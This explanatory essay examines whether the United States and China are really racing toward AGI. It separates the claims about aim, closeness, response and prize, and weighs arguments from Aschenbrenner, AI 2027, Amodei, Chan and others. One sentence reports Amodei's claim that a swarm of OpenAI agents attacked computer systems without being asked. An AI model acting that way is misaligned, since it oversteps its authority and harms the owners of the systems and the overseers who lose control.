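# Is there a United States–China AI race? The disputed evidence behind a premise of AI risk arguments

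## What it means to say that the United States and China are racing

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from companies in the United States and China, and American politicians, executives and researchers often describe the two countries as racing to build the most powerful ones. In many arguments about the dangers of AI, people take this race for granted and reason roughly as follows. Making a powerful AI system safe takes time and money that its developer could have spent making it more powerful. A country that spends them on safety falls behind a rival that does not. The rival will build the system anyway, so the careful country loses its place without making the world safer. Each side can reason this way about the other, so neither slows down.

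People who accept the inference disagree about what to do with it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat it as a warning. They argue that a race would shorten the time for learning to control advanced AI, draw money and researchers away from that work, and favour developers who skip it, a dynamic that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman formally modelled in 2016. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who write that officials unable to accept lagging behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI, and compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

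Others take the same inference as a reason to go faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a comfortable lead and then give up part of it to work on safety. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a cruder version from the debate over regulation, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums up as "win first, tidy up later". He thinks it assumes that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that dropping the rules speeds developers up, and that the extra speed does more for national security than the rules did. He rejects all three assumptions. Only the first has much to do with a race, though. The other two concern the effects of regulation, so a person could accept every claim made about China and still want strict rules at home.

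### Four claims in one word

The race premise is the assumption that the United States and China are each trying to reach the most powerful AI first. It combines four claims: China wants to be first (*aim*), China is near enough to the United States for its progress to matter (*closeness*), each side speeds up because of the other (*response*), and being first brings a large and lasting gain (*prize*).

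Each of these can be true when the other three are false. Imagine two parties of climbers on one mountain, and people in the valley who would say that they are racing in all of the following cases. Only aim holds if the lower party badly wants to reach the summit first, but it is two days behind, neither party has changed its pace because of the other, and there is nothing at the top except a view. Only closeness holds if the lower party is fifty metres behind but consists of botanists who will turn back once they have their plants. Only response holds if the parties are two days apart and don't care about being first, but each hurries because it has seen the other hurrying and fears a storm. Only the prize is present if a fortune lies on the summit for whoever arrives first, but the lower party is far down the slope, has never heard of it and is in no hurry.

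The four claims also need different kinds of evidence. A government's publications and spending are evidence about its aim, and test scores and chip supplies are evidence about how close the two countries are. The claim about response requires evidence that one country changed course because of something the other did, which is harder to show than that both are moving fast. The claim about the prize rests on forecasts, because it concerns machines that do not exist yet.

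Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, separates several of these claims in a short column, *China, the United States, and the AI Race*. He quotes an estimate by David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, that China is perhaps three to six months behind, and adds that nobody can be certain of it. He then asks what could happen in six months that would put the winner in a "categorically different situation". He also suspects that China is pursuing a different goal, centered on factories and robots. So he more or less accepts that the two countries are close, but doubts that there is a prize for winning and that both are pursuing the same goal. Someone who hears only that China is "three to six months behind in the AI race" will probably accept all four claims at once.

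Believing that the two countries are responding to each other can lead them to do so. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing now, but they think it might feel compelled to start if the story of a race takes hold.

### The terms of the argument

The supposed race is usually towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, with Rendall and colleagues setting the standard at the level of the most competent humans, while Froman requires a system that improves itself and surpasses human beings. He doubts that anyone would recognise the moment when AI crossed that threshold. Forecasts also vary. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts put a 50% chance on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated dates have quickly moved earlier since then, and a few researchers hold that AGI has already arrived.

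Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. It might follow soon after AGI, because AI systems that can do AI research could build better systems, which would then do the research better still. Writers call this an intelligence explosion. It is the main reason anyone thinks a lead of a few months could matter, since a small head start might grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Some analysts worry that a superintelligent system could neutralise a nuclear deterrent by locating an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or by designing a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon answers that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. Others expect that spying would soon let rivals catch up. Rendall and colleagues,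 who report both sides, compare humans speculating about this to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The evidence available today seems unlikely to settle the dispute.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models. It comes from advanced chips, so any government with some control over the chip supply has some control over AI. Export controls here are the American rules that limit the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

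Open-weight releases and distillation help a follower catch up cheaply. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, so anyone can download and run it. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives the weaker model abilities that its developer did not have to work out from scratch.

### How the claim entered American policy

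American alarm dates from 2017. In July of that year the Chinese government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, echoed that timetable at a conference in Washington. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) reports him saying that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate by 2030. He disliked the phrase "arms race", partly because it treats AI as a weapon when it can also make a company or an economy more effective. Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence Sputnik Moment Is Now* (2017) reports that at the same event Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, called for a response from the top of the government like the one that followed the Soviet Union's first satellite in 1957.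 It also gives a slightly slower estimate from Schmidt, that the United States would keep its lead for five more years and China would then pass it "extremely quickly".

Schmidt and Work went on to lead the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security officials that delivered its final report in March 2021. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they called China "an AI peer in many areas", took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade, and wrote that the United States must win the AI competition. The letter is clear that the two countries are close and that the United States should aim to win, but it is much vaguer about the prize. Schmidt and Work wrote of prosperity, security and democratic values, and asked for $40 billion for research, armed forces that were "AI-ready" by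 2025 and new chip factories. They did not mention AGI or specify a point at which the competition would be won.

In October 2022 the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued two rules to limit China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips, maintain supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), a law firm's summary, describes a sweeping change and a new approach of "technology containment". The official reason was military, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) refers to "certain high-end chips used in military applications". Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) records that AI was included as one of the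 things that such chips and supercomputers make possible.

Fear of losing a race to AGI was part of the reason for the controls, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article openly critical of the race story. Its evidence on this point is mostly biographical. For instance, one person who helped prepare the controls had researched existential risk at Oxford and worked for the 2021 commission. The article says these ideas spread more widely after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a month or so after the controls came out. Senior officials then grew more worried that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. This strong form of the prize claim seems to have become central to policy later than the other three claims.

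By 2024 at least one official body was explicitly using the language of a race. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI and modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

The second Trump administration kept the word "race" but changed what counts as winning. On July 23, 2025, the White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) under the title "Winning the Race". The plan opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its introduction compares this to the space race and does not name China, although Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, like most readers, took China to be the opponent. The plan calls for the most powerful AI systems in the world but never uses the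 terms AGI or superintelligence. According to the plan, whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Sacks said winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction.

A contest for market share and a contest for AGI call for different policies. If the first country to build AGI gains permanent dominance, selling chips to the other is reckless. But if the country with the most customers wins, refusing to sell chips gives away business. Transformer reports that this is why Sacks preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips. Releasing open-weight models gives a technical lead to anyone who downloads them, which hurts in a contest for AGI, but the White House credits these models with "geostrategic value" because they could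 become global standards. The administration has not fully followed either approach. Its plan calls for stricter enforcement of the chip controls, but it later allowed Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, to ship its powerful H200 to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take the loosening as a sign that the United States itself has not consistently behaved like a country in a race.

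The slogan has outlived these differences. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump proclaimed in September 2026, without specifying what there was to win.

### States and companies

In both countries, companies rather than governments build frontier models, and the American companies compete with each other for customers, investors and researchers whatever happens in China. The inference that racing makes developers less careful about safety applies to firms as well as to countries. Some OpenAI researchers, alarmed by the company's pace, left to found Anthropic, which is now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

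A race between companies differs from a race between states in who could stop it. A government can impose the same safety rule on every company in its territory, so that no company falls behind another by complying. No authority has that power over the United States and China, which is why Rendall and colleagues think that a race to the bottom between states is so much harder to regulate. If the pressure on American developers comes mainly from other American developers, Congress could relieve it by passing a law. The claim that the United States is racing China makes such a law look self-defeating. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025, he said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In March 2025, OpenAI warned the White House of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and in the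 same submission, as Abiri notes, it complained about the burden of AI rules in the American states. Such companies may well believe what they say about China, but they also have an interest in others believing it.

A country's companies and its government do not always want the same thing. Nvidia has called the export controls "misguided" and maintains that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, a strategy that would fit poorly with a race for sole possession of AGI. In China, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they are pursuing AGI, but according to Transformer, the government's main programme for spreading AI through the economy does not mention it. The claim that China wants to be first could therefore be true of a Chinese laboratory but not of the Chinese government.

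## The case that China is racing toward AGI

People who warn of a race often predict that China's leaders will want AGI once they understand what it could do for them, and that China could then catch up fast. They rarely claim to have found a Chinese plan for reaching AGI first. Some add that China's intentions hardly matter, because a close rival will overtake anyone who stops, even if it wasn't trying to win.

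### A Party that has yet to wake up

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the prediction in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the book-length essay he released in June 2024. He expected AGI as early as 2027, though Kannegieter (2024) thought the assumptions behind that date needed more scrutiny. To show what a lead would be worth, Aschenbrenner starts with the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition faced an Iraqi army of about its own size, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner supposes that billions of automated scientists would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would be worth as much as the coalition's lead of two or three decades. If AI systems improve one another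 fast enough, he thinks a few months might be enough.

In 2024 he rated Chinese models as equal at best to those of second-tier American laboratories. He wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "wakes up to AGI", and did not say that China was already trying to build it. He expected the Party to notice, as he expected the American government to, when models began to automate software engineering and companies built trillion-dollar data centres. His precedent for catching up was Google, which looked far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

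Once China recognised the importance of AGI, he argued, it could "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, which he thought good enough, if expensive. He expected the largest data centres to run short of electricity before chips, and in a decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the whole United States has. He thought the American lead in algorithms might soon be worth as much as a data centre ten or even a hundred times bigger, but that the laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that Chinese spies could easily steal them. Or the spies could copy the weights, the parameters of a finished model, and China could use that American model to begin its own intelligence explosion.

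Theft would also erase the lead he wants to use for safety. Developers might need to stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure they still control their systems, which a country could do with a lead of two years but not two months. He has little hope for a treaty, because each side would be tempted to break it and would fear that the other was about to.

Aschenbrenner gives reasons for closeness and for the prize that readers can examine individually. On China's aim, he offers only a forecast and the Party's record of repression. That record is a good reason to fear a Chinese superintelligence, but it isn't evidence of whether Beijing is trying to build one. "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP," he writes, yet he recommends assuming a "full-throated Chinese AGI effort". *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his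 story "performative", meaning that it helps bring about the race it describes.

### The rival six months behind

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar prediction into a dated story, based on existing trends and about 25 tabletop exercises. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has the best models. A Chinese company, DeepCent, has impressive researchers but too few chips, and is about six months behind. Until mid-2026 China's leader, who prefers factories and distrusts software companies, does not want to race. Then hawks in the Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race, and he commits fully. He starts to nationalise AI research and sends more than 80% of the country's new AI chips to one data centre beside a nuclear power station. But China has only about 12% of the world's AI compute and is falling behind on algorithms, so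 its intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights. In a shorter summary of *AI 2027*, they succeed in 2027.

In the story, the Chinese company DeepCent makes delay risky for OpenBrain, which automates its own research to beat both China and its American competitors. But those American competitors are three to nine months behind OpenBrain, and DeepCent is no closer, so OpenBrain would still face close competition without China.

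The scenario shows how aim, closeness and response could all come to hold at once, with the response creating the aim. It is a forecast, though, and the mid-2026 date it gave for China to start racing toward AGI has passed. At the end of October, Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, still treated the pooling of China's compute as a "what if". China may start racing later than Kokotajlo and colleagues guessed, but the longer it takes, the less weight their forecast deserves.

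### The Commission's recommendation

Jacob Helberg, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told Reuters in November 2024 that "China is racing towards AGI." The commission had just released its annual report to Congress, whose top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

The report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but it mentions AGI only a handful of times, always where it recommends that the United States build it. It contains no evidence for Helberg's statement. The Commission did describe China's wish to lead the world in AI and to protect its industry against American restrictions, but a government could want both without wanting AGI. The report also shows signs of haste. It refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and in a single sentence it defines AGI both as AI that is "as good as or better than" people in every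 domain and as AI that surpasses the sharpest minds at every task. This makes it hard to know what would count as success for the programme.

The commission's mistake about a product name doesn't make AGI matter less, and published documents reveal little about what Beijing has decided in private. But that means Helberg had no public grounds for his certainty either, and a commission that filled 793 pages would presumably have printed better evidence if it had any that it could publish. The recommendation assumes that China is aiming for AGI and that AGI is a prize worth racing for, but it supports neither assumption. It is better evidence of how the United States is responding, since it shows American officials calling for speed because of what they believe about China.

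### The Believer's evidence

In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published a more serious attempt to find evidence that China is aiming for AGI. It is an anonymously written debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing the United States to AGI, and a "Skeptic". The Believer starts with evidence about the state. The Politburo, the Party's top leadership, stressed developing "artificial general intelligence" in spring 2023, though the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, called it the "strategic commanding height in great power competition" in the Party's main newspaper.

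The Believer then argues that the mood changed because of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had startled Americans that January. DeepSeek's founder met Xi and the premier within weeks. The investor Allen Zhu, who had called AGI advocates "delusional" a year earlier, said DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI". The Bank of China had also promised a trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years. Several heads of Chinese laboratories openly said AGI was their goal.

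The Believer also answers most of the contrary evidence. Nobody in China has built a cluster of 100,000 chips, but the Believer says this is only because export controls keep China from getting them. Prominent Chinese thinkers worry that AGI could threaten human existence, and the Believer infers that they must think AGI is possible. When Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang says that China will not engage in "unrestrained international competition", the Believer thinks he is only trying not to frighten the Americans.

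No official statement could count against the Believer if talk of AGI reveals China's aim and denials of a race hide it. It is sounder to infer that people who fear AGI believe in it, but they may well prefer not to race towards it. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic won the debate, especially on government policy, and that the Believer was strongest on the change since DeepSeek. All of this evidence concerns China's aim, because the debate deliberately left out whether China could succeed.

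### Slowing down without falling behind

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, can make his argument with a much weaker claim about what China wants. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he worried that if the United States and China were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead with AI because it has so much economic and military value. According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), he still thought in January 2026 that slowing down was impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless.

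By September he had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems without being asked to. He thought that even an extra year or two spent making AI safe could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

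Amodei wrote that if the democracies slow AI development by themselves, their slowdown must be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes such as China. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), which is hostile to him, quotes the passage. If the lead over China were six months, American companies could spend six extra months on safety and end up level, but a seventh would put a Chinese project in front. Amodei fears that this project would either lose control of its AI or keep control and dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

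So he wants to lengthen the American lead in order to use it. He would stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, crack down on smuggling and unauthorised distillation, and tighten security at American laboratories. Anthropic had argued in May 2026 that Chinese efforts "trail closely" because of smuggling and distillation, and that stopping both might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

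The six-month calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep their speed while American developers slowed down, but the Chinese developers would slow down too to the extent that they learn from American models. Parrack also thinks that a few months of research is the wrong measure of the American advantage. He estimates that the United States has about nine times China's compute, and concludes that this lead is probably large enough for the United States to pace itself.

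Amodei's argument rests on how close China is to the United States in AI and how much the winner would gain. About China's aims, he needs to claim only that Chinese developers would not slow down too. Shultz complains that he gives no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Amodei does leave room for an agreement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* again called for both export controls and coordination with China on safety, and insisted that authoritarian states must not "build AI first". Chinese commentators saw a contradiction. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports that Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Leavy (2026) criticized the plan from the opposite direction, calling it a "gift to China"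 in the title of an article.

Amodei gives too little support for his claim about what the winner would gain. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that a country needs more than a better model to produce drones. It also has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the soldiers, and it can lead in models while trailing in all of these. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform armed forces and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. The article allows that AI might be different if it can improve itself.

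### What outsiders cannot know

None of these writers knows what China's leaders say in private. China could have adopted an AGI programme without announcing it, as the United States once hid the Manhattan Project, so the absence of a public plan is weaker evidence against such a programme than it seems. But satellites and chip suppliers would probably reveal a programme as large as the one in *AI 2027*, which gathers millions of chips at a single site. A small research team, or a plot to steal one model, would be much easier to hide. ChinaTalk suggests watching for a radical concentration of resources together with a change of tone in public statements. The possibility of a secret programme should make anyone less confident that China is not racing, but it is not evidence that China is racing.

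Intentions can also change quickly. Within eight months, Amodei went from calling a slowdown impossible to proposing one, and Xi could change course at least as fast. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, so how much a change of mind in Beijing should worry Americans depends largely on how close China already is.

If China is close behind in AI, it puts pressure on the United States whatever it intends. American developers who badly want to be first cannot tell whether China is racing them, and they will not slow down to find out. This argument supports the claims that the two countries are close and that the United States is responding to China, without any claim about China's aim. It is probably the hardest part of the case to dismiss, but the United States could feel chased even if China is not racing.

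Preparing for the worst also has drawbacks. It makes sense to guard American laboratories against theft whether or not China is racing. Rushing to build AGI in the United States is riskier, because Chinese leaders are just as uncertain about American intentions. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

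## The case that China is not racing toward AGI

Several people who study Chinese AI policy think the race premise is wrong about China, but they reject different parts of it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk, thinks the race to AGI is between American companies and the Chinese contender is largely a story told by Americans. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, thinks Chinese companies are competing fiercely, but mainly to make AI cheaper, spread it widely and put it into robots. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate accepts that some Chinese founders want AGI but doubts that anyone in China will pay for it. Evidence against one of these views may not count against the others. For example, a leaked recording of a Chinese founder vowing to build AGI would challenge Ó hÉigeartaigh's view but not that of the Skeptic, who already believes such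 founders exist.

### A race between American companies

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made the most sweeping argument in September 2025, in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and think today's methods are probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and may not even want AGI as Americans use the term. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw a government that hopes AI will help the economy stop depending on cheap exports, and no sign of a Manhattan Project. American companies, they argued, race each other and bring up Chinese AGI when they want power stations, copyrighted training data or relief from state laws.

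Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion elsewhere that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore denies that China is racing toward AGI. He also thinks American companies hurry because of one another, not because of China. But he accepts more of the race premise than his headline suggests. He and Loke described two Chinese models from 2024, Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3, as matching Western frontier performance, which comes close to accepting that China is near the United States in capability. He also finds it plausible that AI will one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, in a passage from his paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) quote in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*.

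That helps explain why he calls the fiction dangerous. If there might be a prize, a false story about a race could start a real one. Transformer reports a small example from Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan. At a meeting there, a Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it shows how the story could weaken the people in China most likely to favour slowing down.

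American executives could have selfish reasons for saying that China is racing and still be right. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's point does show that hearing the claim from many people in Washington adds little evidence if they all heard it from the same few companies. Agreement among the sceptics calls for similar caution. Transformer's article draws on research that its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and it also quotes Chan, so these writers are not reaching their conclusions independently.

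Ó hÉigeartaigh would be wrong about China's aim if China made AGI a national goal and gathered the country's chips for it, and wrong about the American response if there were proof that Chinese rivals had made American companies speed up. He and Loke write in The Wire China that Chinese open-weight models have already led American companies, including OpenAI, to change their decisions about releasing open models. This is mild evidence against his claim about the response, because it concerns how the companies release models and not how fast they build them, but it does mean that China affects what they do as well as what they tell politicians.

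### Racing for something else

In his 2026 testimony to a House of Representatives committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan said that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI but want a general-purpose technology that will improve manufacturing, medicine, education and much else. He thinks the Chinese AI industry as a whole is mostly competing in races other than the one to AGI.

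Chinese developers have fewer chips and less money than American ones, so they try to get more out of each chip. Many of their models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the model's parameters for each fragment of text. They also rely on quantization, which stores those parameters as less precise numbers so the model takes up less memory. American developers also work on efficiency, but Chan thinks it is much more central to Chinese research.

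Chinese and American companies are also competing for users. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Airbnb's chief executive has said that the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

Chinese companies also want to put AI into physical things. The robot maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators produce training data for robots. On the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Chan called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning they take AI very seriously without focusing on AGI as the goal.

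Chan denies only that China is aiming to build the most powerful AI. He doesn't deny that China is close, since he puts its best models several months or more behind. His testimony supports the other side's claim that the two governments are reacting to each other, at least over chips. He says that China does have a "Manhattan Project-like program", but that its purpose is to make semiconductors without foreign help. China had wanted this for decades, and in his account American controls on chips and chipmaking machines greatly accelerated the effort. A China with plenty of its own chips would also be better placed to build AGI, whatever it wanted them for.

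The best evidence that Beijing has a different aim is its response to looser US chip controls. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan notes that after Washington relaxed its rules on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports of it to favour Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought that getting there first would be decisive, would surely want those chips at once. Beijing may have reasoned that it cannot win a long contest while it depends on an American supplier. Even so, it accepted slower progress, which is hard to reconcile with trying to reach AGI first within a few years.

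Even if China is not racing toward AGI, it may still take competition with the United States seriously. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared on the podcast with Chan, agreed that "race" is too simple a word. But he thought that racing was "more baked into the dynamic in China", while Americans use it more as a justification for policies. An essay in American Affairs criticises Americans for judging the contest by the measures they prefer, which are test scores, the size of data centres and the time left until AGI. It points out that China became a peer competitor by selling good enough products very cheaply. China could therefore do American companies a lot of harm even if it had no interest in AGI.

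Chan's argument would be refuted if Chinese developers obtained many more chips and, with the state's encouragement, used most of them to train ever larger models. The focus on efficiency would then look like a temporary result of scarcity.

### AI as a means to other ends

China's leadership might prefer putting AI in factories to pursuing AGI because of how the Communist Party judges technology, according to Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He told Transformer that the party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. He thinks the AI Plus plan, the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy, continues this "very instrumental" way of thinking.

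Sheehan returned to the subject in an interview published in September in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026). He said that Americans fit every development into a story about AGI, so they wonder whether each safety incident or solved mathematical problem means AGI is close. China's leaders, he said, look at the same events without that story in mind. Sheehan does not think this proves the Americans wrong. He also said that AI is now "far and away" the technology that China's leaders care about most, whereas ChinaTalk had described it in April 2025 as one priority among many. If both descriptions were accurate when they were made, China's leaders have come to care much more about AI without making AGI their goal.

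Sheehan also denies the claim about aim, but he accepts part of the claim about response. He says the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down alone. He has doubts, however, about what the winner would gain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities, and Sheehan reports that people who work on nuclear security find this very hard to believe.

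An instrumental attitude toward AI could lead to AGI as easily as away from it. A government that judges AI by its economic results would want AGI if it came to expect enormous economic results from it. According to ChinaTalk, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has already made this economic case, arguing that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so a system able to do most of what people can do would create the world's largest industry. Even if Sheehan is right about how China's leaders decide, they could decide differently next year. He would be wrong about their present thinking if they were already giving up nearer-term benefits for AGI, for instance by taking chips away from hospitals and factories to fill one giant training centre.

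### Founders without backers

ChinaTalk's Skeptic does not dispute that the heads of DeepSeek, Moonshot and a few other companies want AGI, but asks who would finance it, starting with the state. The Politburo mentioned "artificial general intelligence" in 2023, and a couple of months later an article in the *People's Daily* explained what this meant, as the party press usually does after a big announcement. The article contrasted specialised AI with AI that can handle many tasks, and described the latter as still in its early stages. The industry ministry then included AGI in a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described were to set up data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters about a hundred times that size.

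The Skeptic also gives little weight to the meetings that followed DeepSeek's success. When Xi received company founders, those from hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD got the most prestigious seats. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the government's annual work report with the premier, but in that report the government promised AI applications, phones and computers. An earlier premier had courted Alibaba's Jack Ma in 2013, yet the state still included Alibaba in its later crackdown on technology companies.

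The Bank of China's trillion yuan covers robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and low-flying aircraft as well as AI models, and the Skeptic expects cautious state bankers to avoid projects that are unlikely to pay off. Private investors are also cautious, and Liang complained that they want a quick return.

The argument about chips is the most interesting, because it answers the Believer's claim that only export controls prevent China from building giant clusters. China added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they are spread across many small data centres and often underused. The Skeptic concludes that China is held back more by a lack of belief in AGI than by a lack of chips. This probably goes too far, because the chips presumably have many owners, and even someone who fervently believed in AGI would have trouble acquiring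 them. But the state could try to bring them together, and Transformer reported in 2026 that it had made no concerted move to do so.

The Skeptic denies that the Chinese state and most investors are aiming for AGI, but concedes that some founders are. A very large, long-term investment in a single AGI laboratory could refute this, as could a government order to pool chips. New events could therefore overturn the Skeptic's position more easily than Sheehan's, which concerns habits of thought that have lasted for years. ChinaTalk concluded that the question "Is China racing to AGI?" wrongly treats China as a single actor.

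### Whether coming first matters

Another reason to doubt the race, which depends little on what China wants, is that the winner might not gain a lasting advantage. Chang Che's September 2026 New Yorker essay, *There Is No A.I. “Race”*, challenges the idea that Chinese advances would be catastrophic on the ground that the first to innovate "is rarely the one who wins". In a passage published by the Lowy Institute, the writer Dan Wang says he is sceptical only of a decisive strategic advantage. He expects Chinese laboratories to be well placed to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence, and notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also questions whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage, and warns that a strategy built on that belief could do more harm than the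 threat it addresses.

Che's rule describes what "rarely" happens, so it allows exceptions, and AI that improves itself might be one. Che and Wang would be refuted if the leader's AI did more and more of the research and its lead kept widening as a result, despite followers' spying, copying and hiring. Arguing that there is no prize to win also doesn't show that China isn't racing, since governments can race for things that turn out to be worth little. Wang describes the Chinese laboratories as "doggedly in pursuit".

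### Catching up by another route

People who believe China is racing can accept nearly everything Chan says about efficiency and robots, and reply that it is compatible with closing the gap at the frontier. Chan says that Chinese companies turned to efficiency "in an effort to keep pace with American AI labs". A developer that gets twice as much from each chip needs half as many to build the same model. A company racing with too few chips would therefore pursue efficiency, as would one that only wants to sell cheap AI. In Chan's example, DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning and agentic tasks, probably with far less compute.

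Robotics may not be a separate race from AGI either. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through machines that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a sudden explosion of intelligence in software. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, is among those who think that true AGI must have a body. For researchers who agree with him, a factory full of robots could be a step towards AGI. Qian suspects that each country pictures AGI in terms of what it already has, chips in the United States and manufacturing in China, and that neither is well placed to recognise what the other is building.

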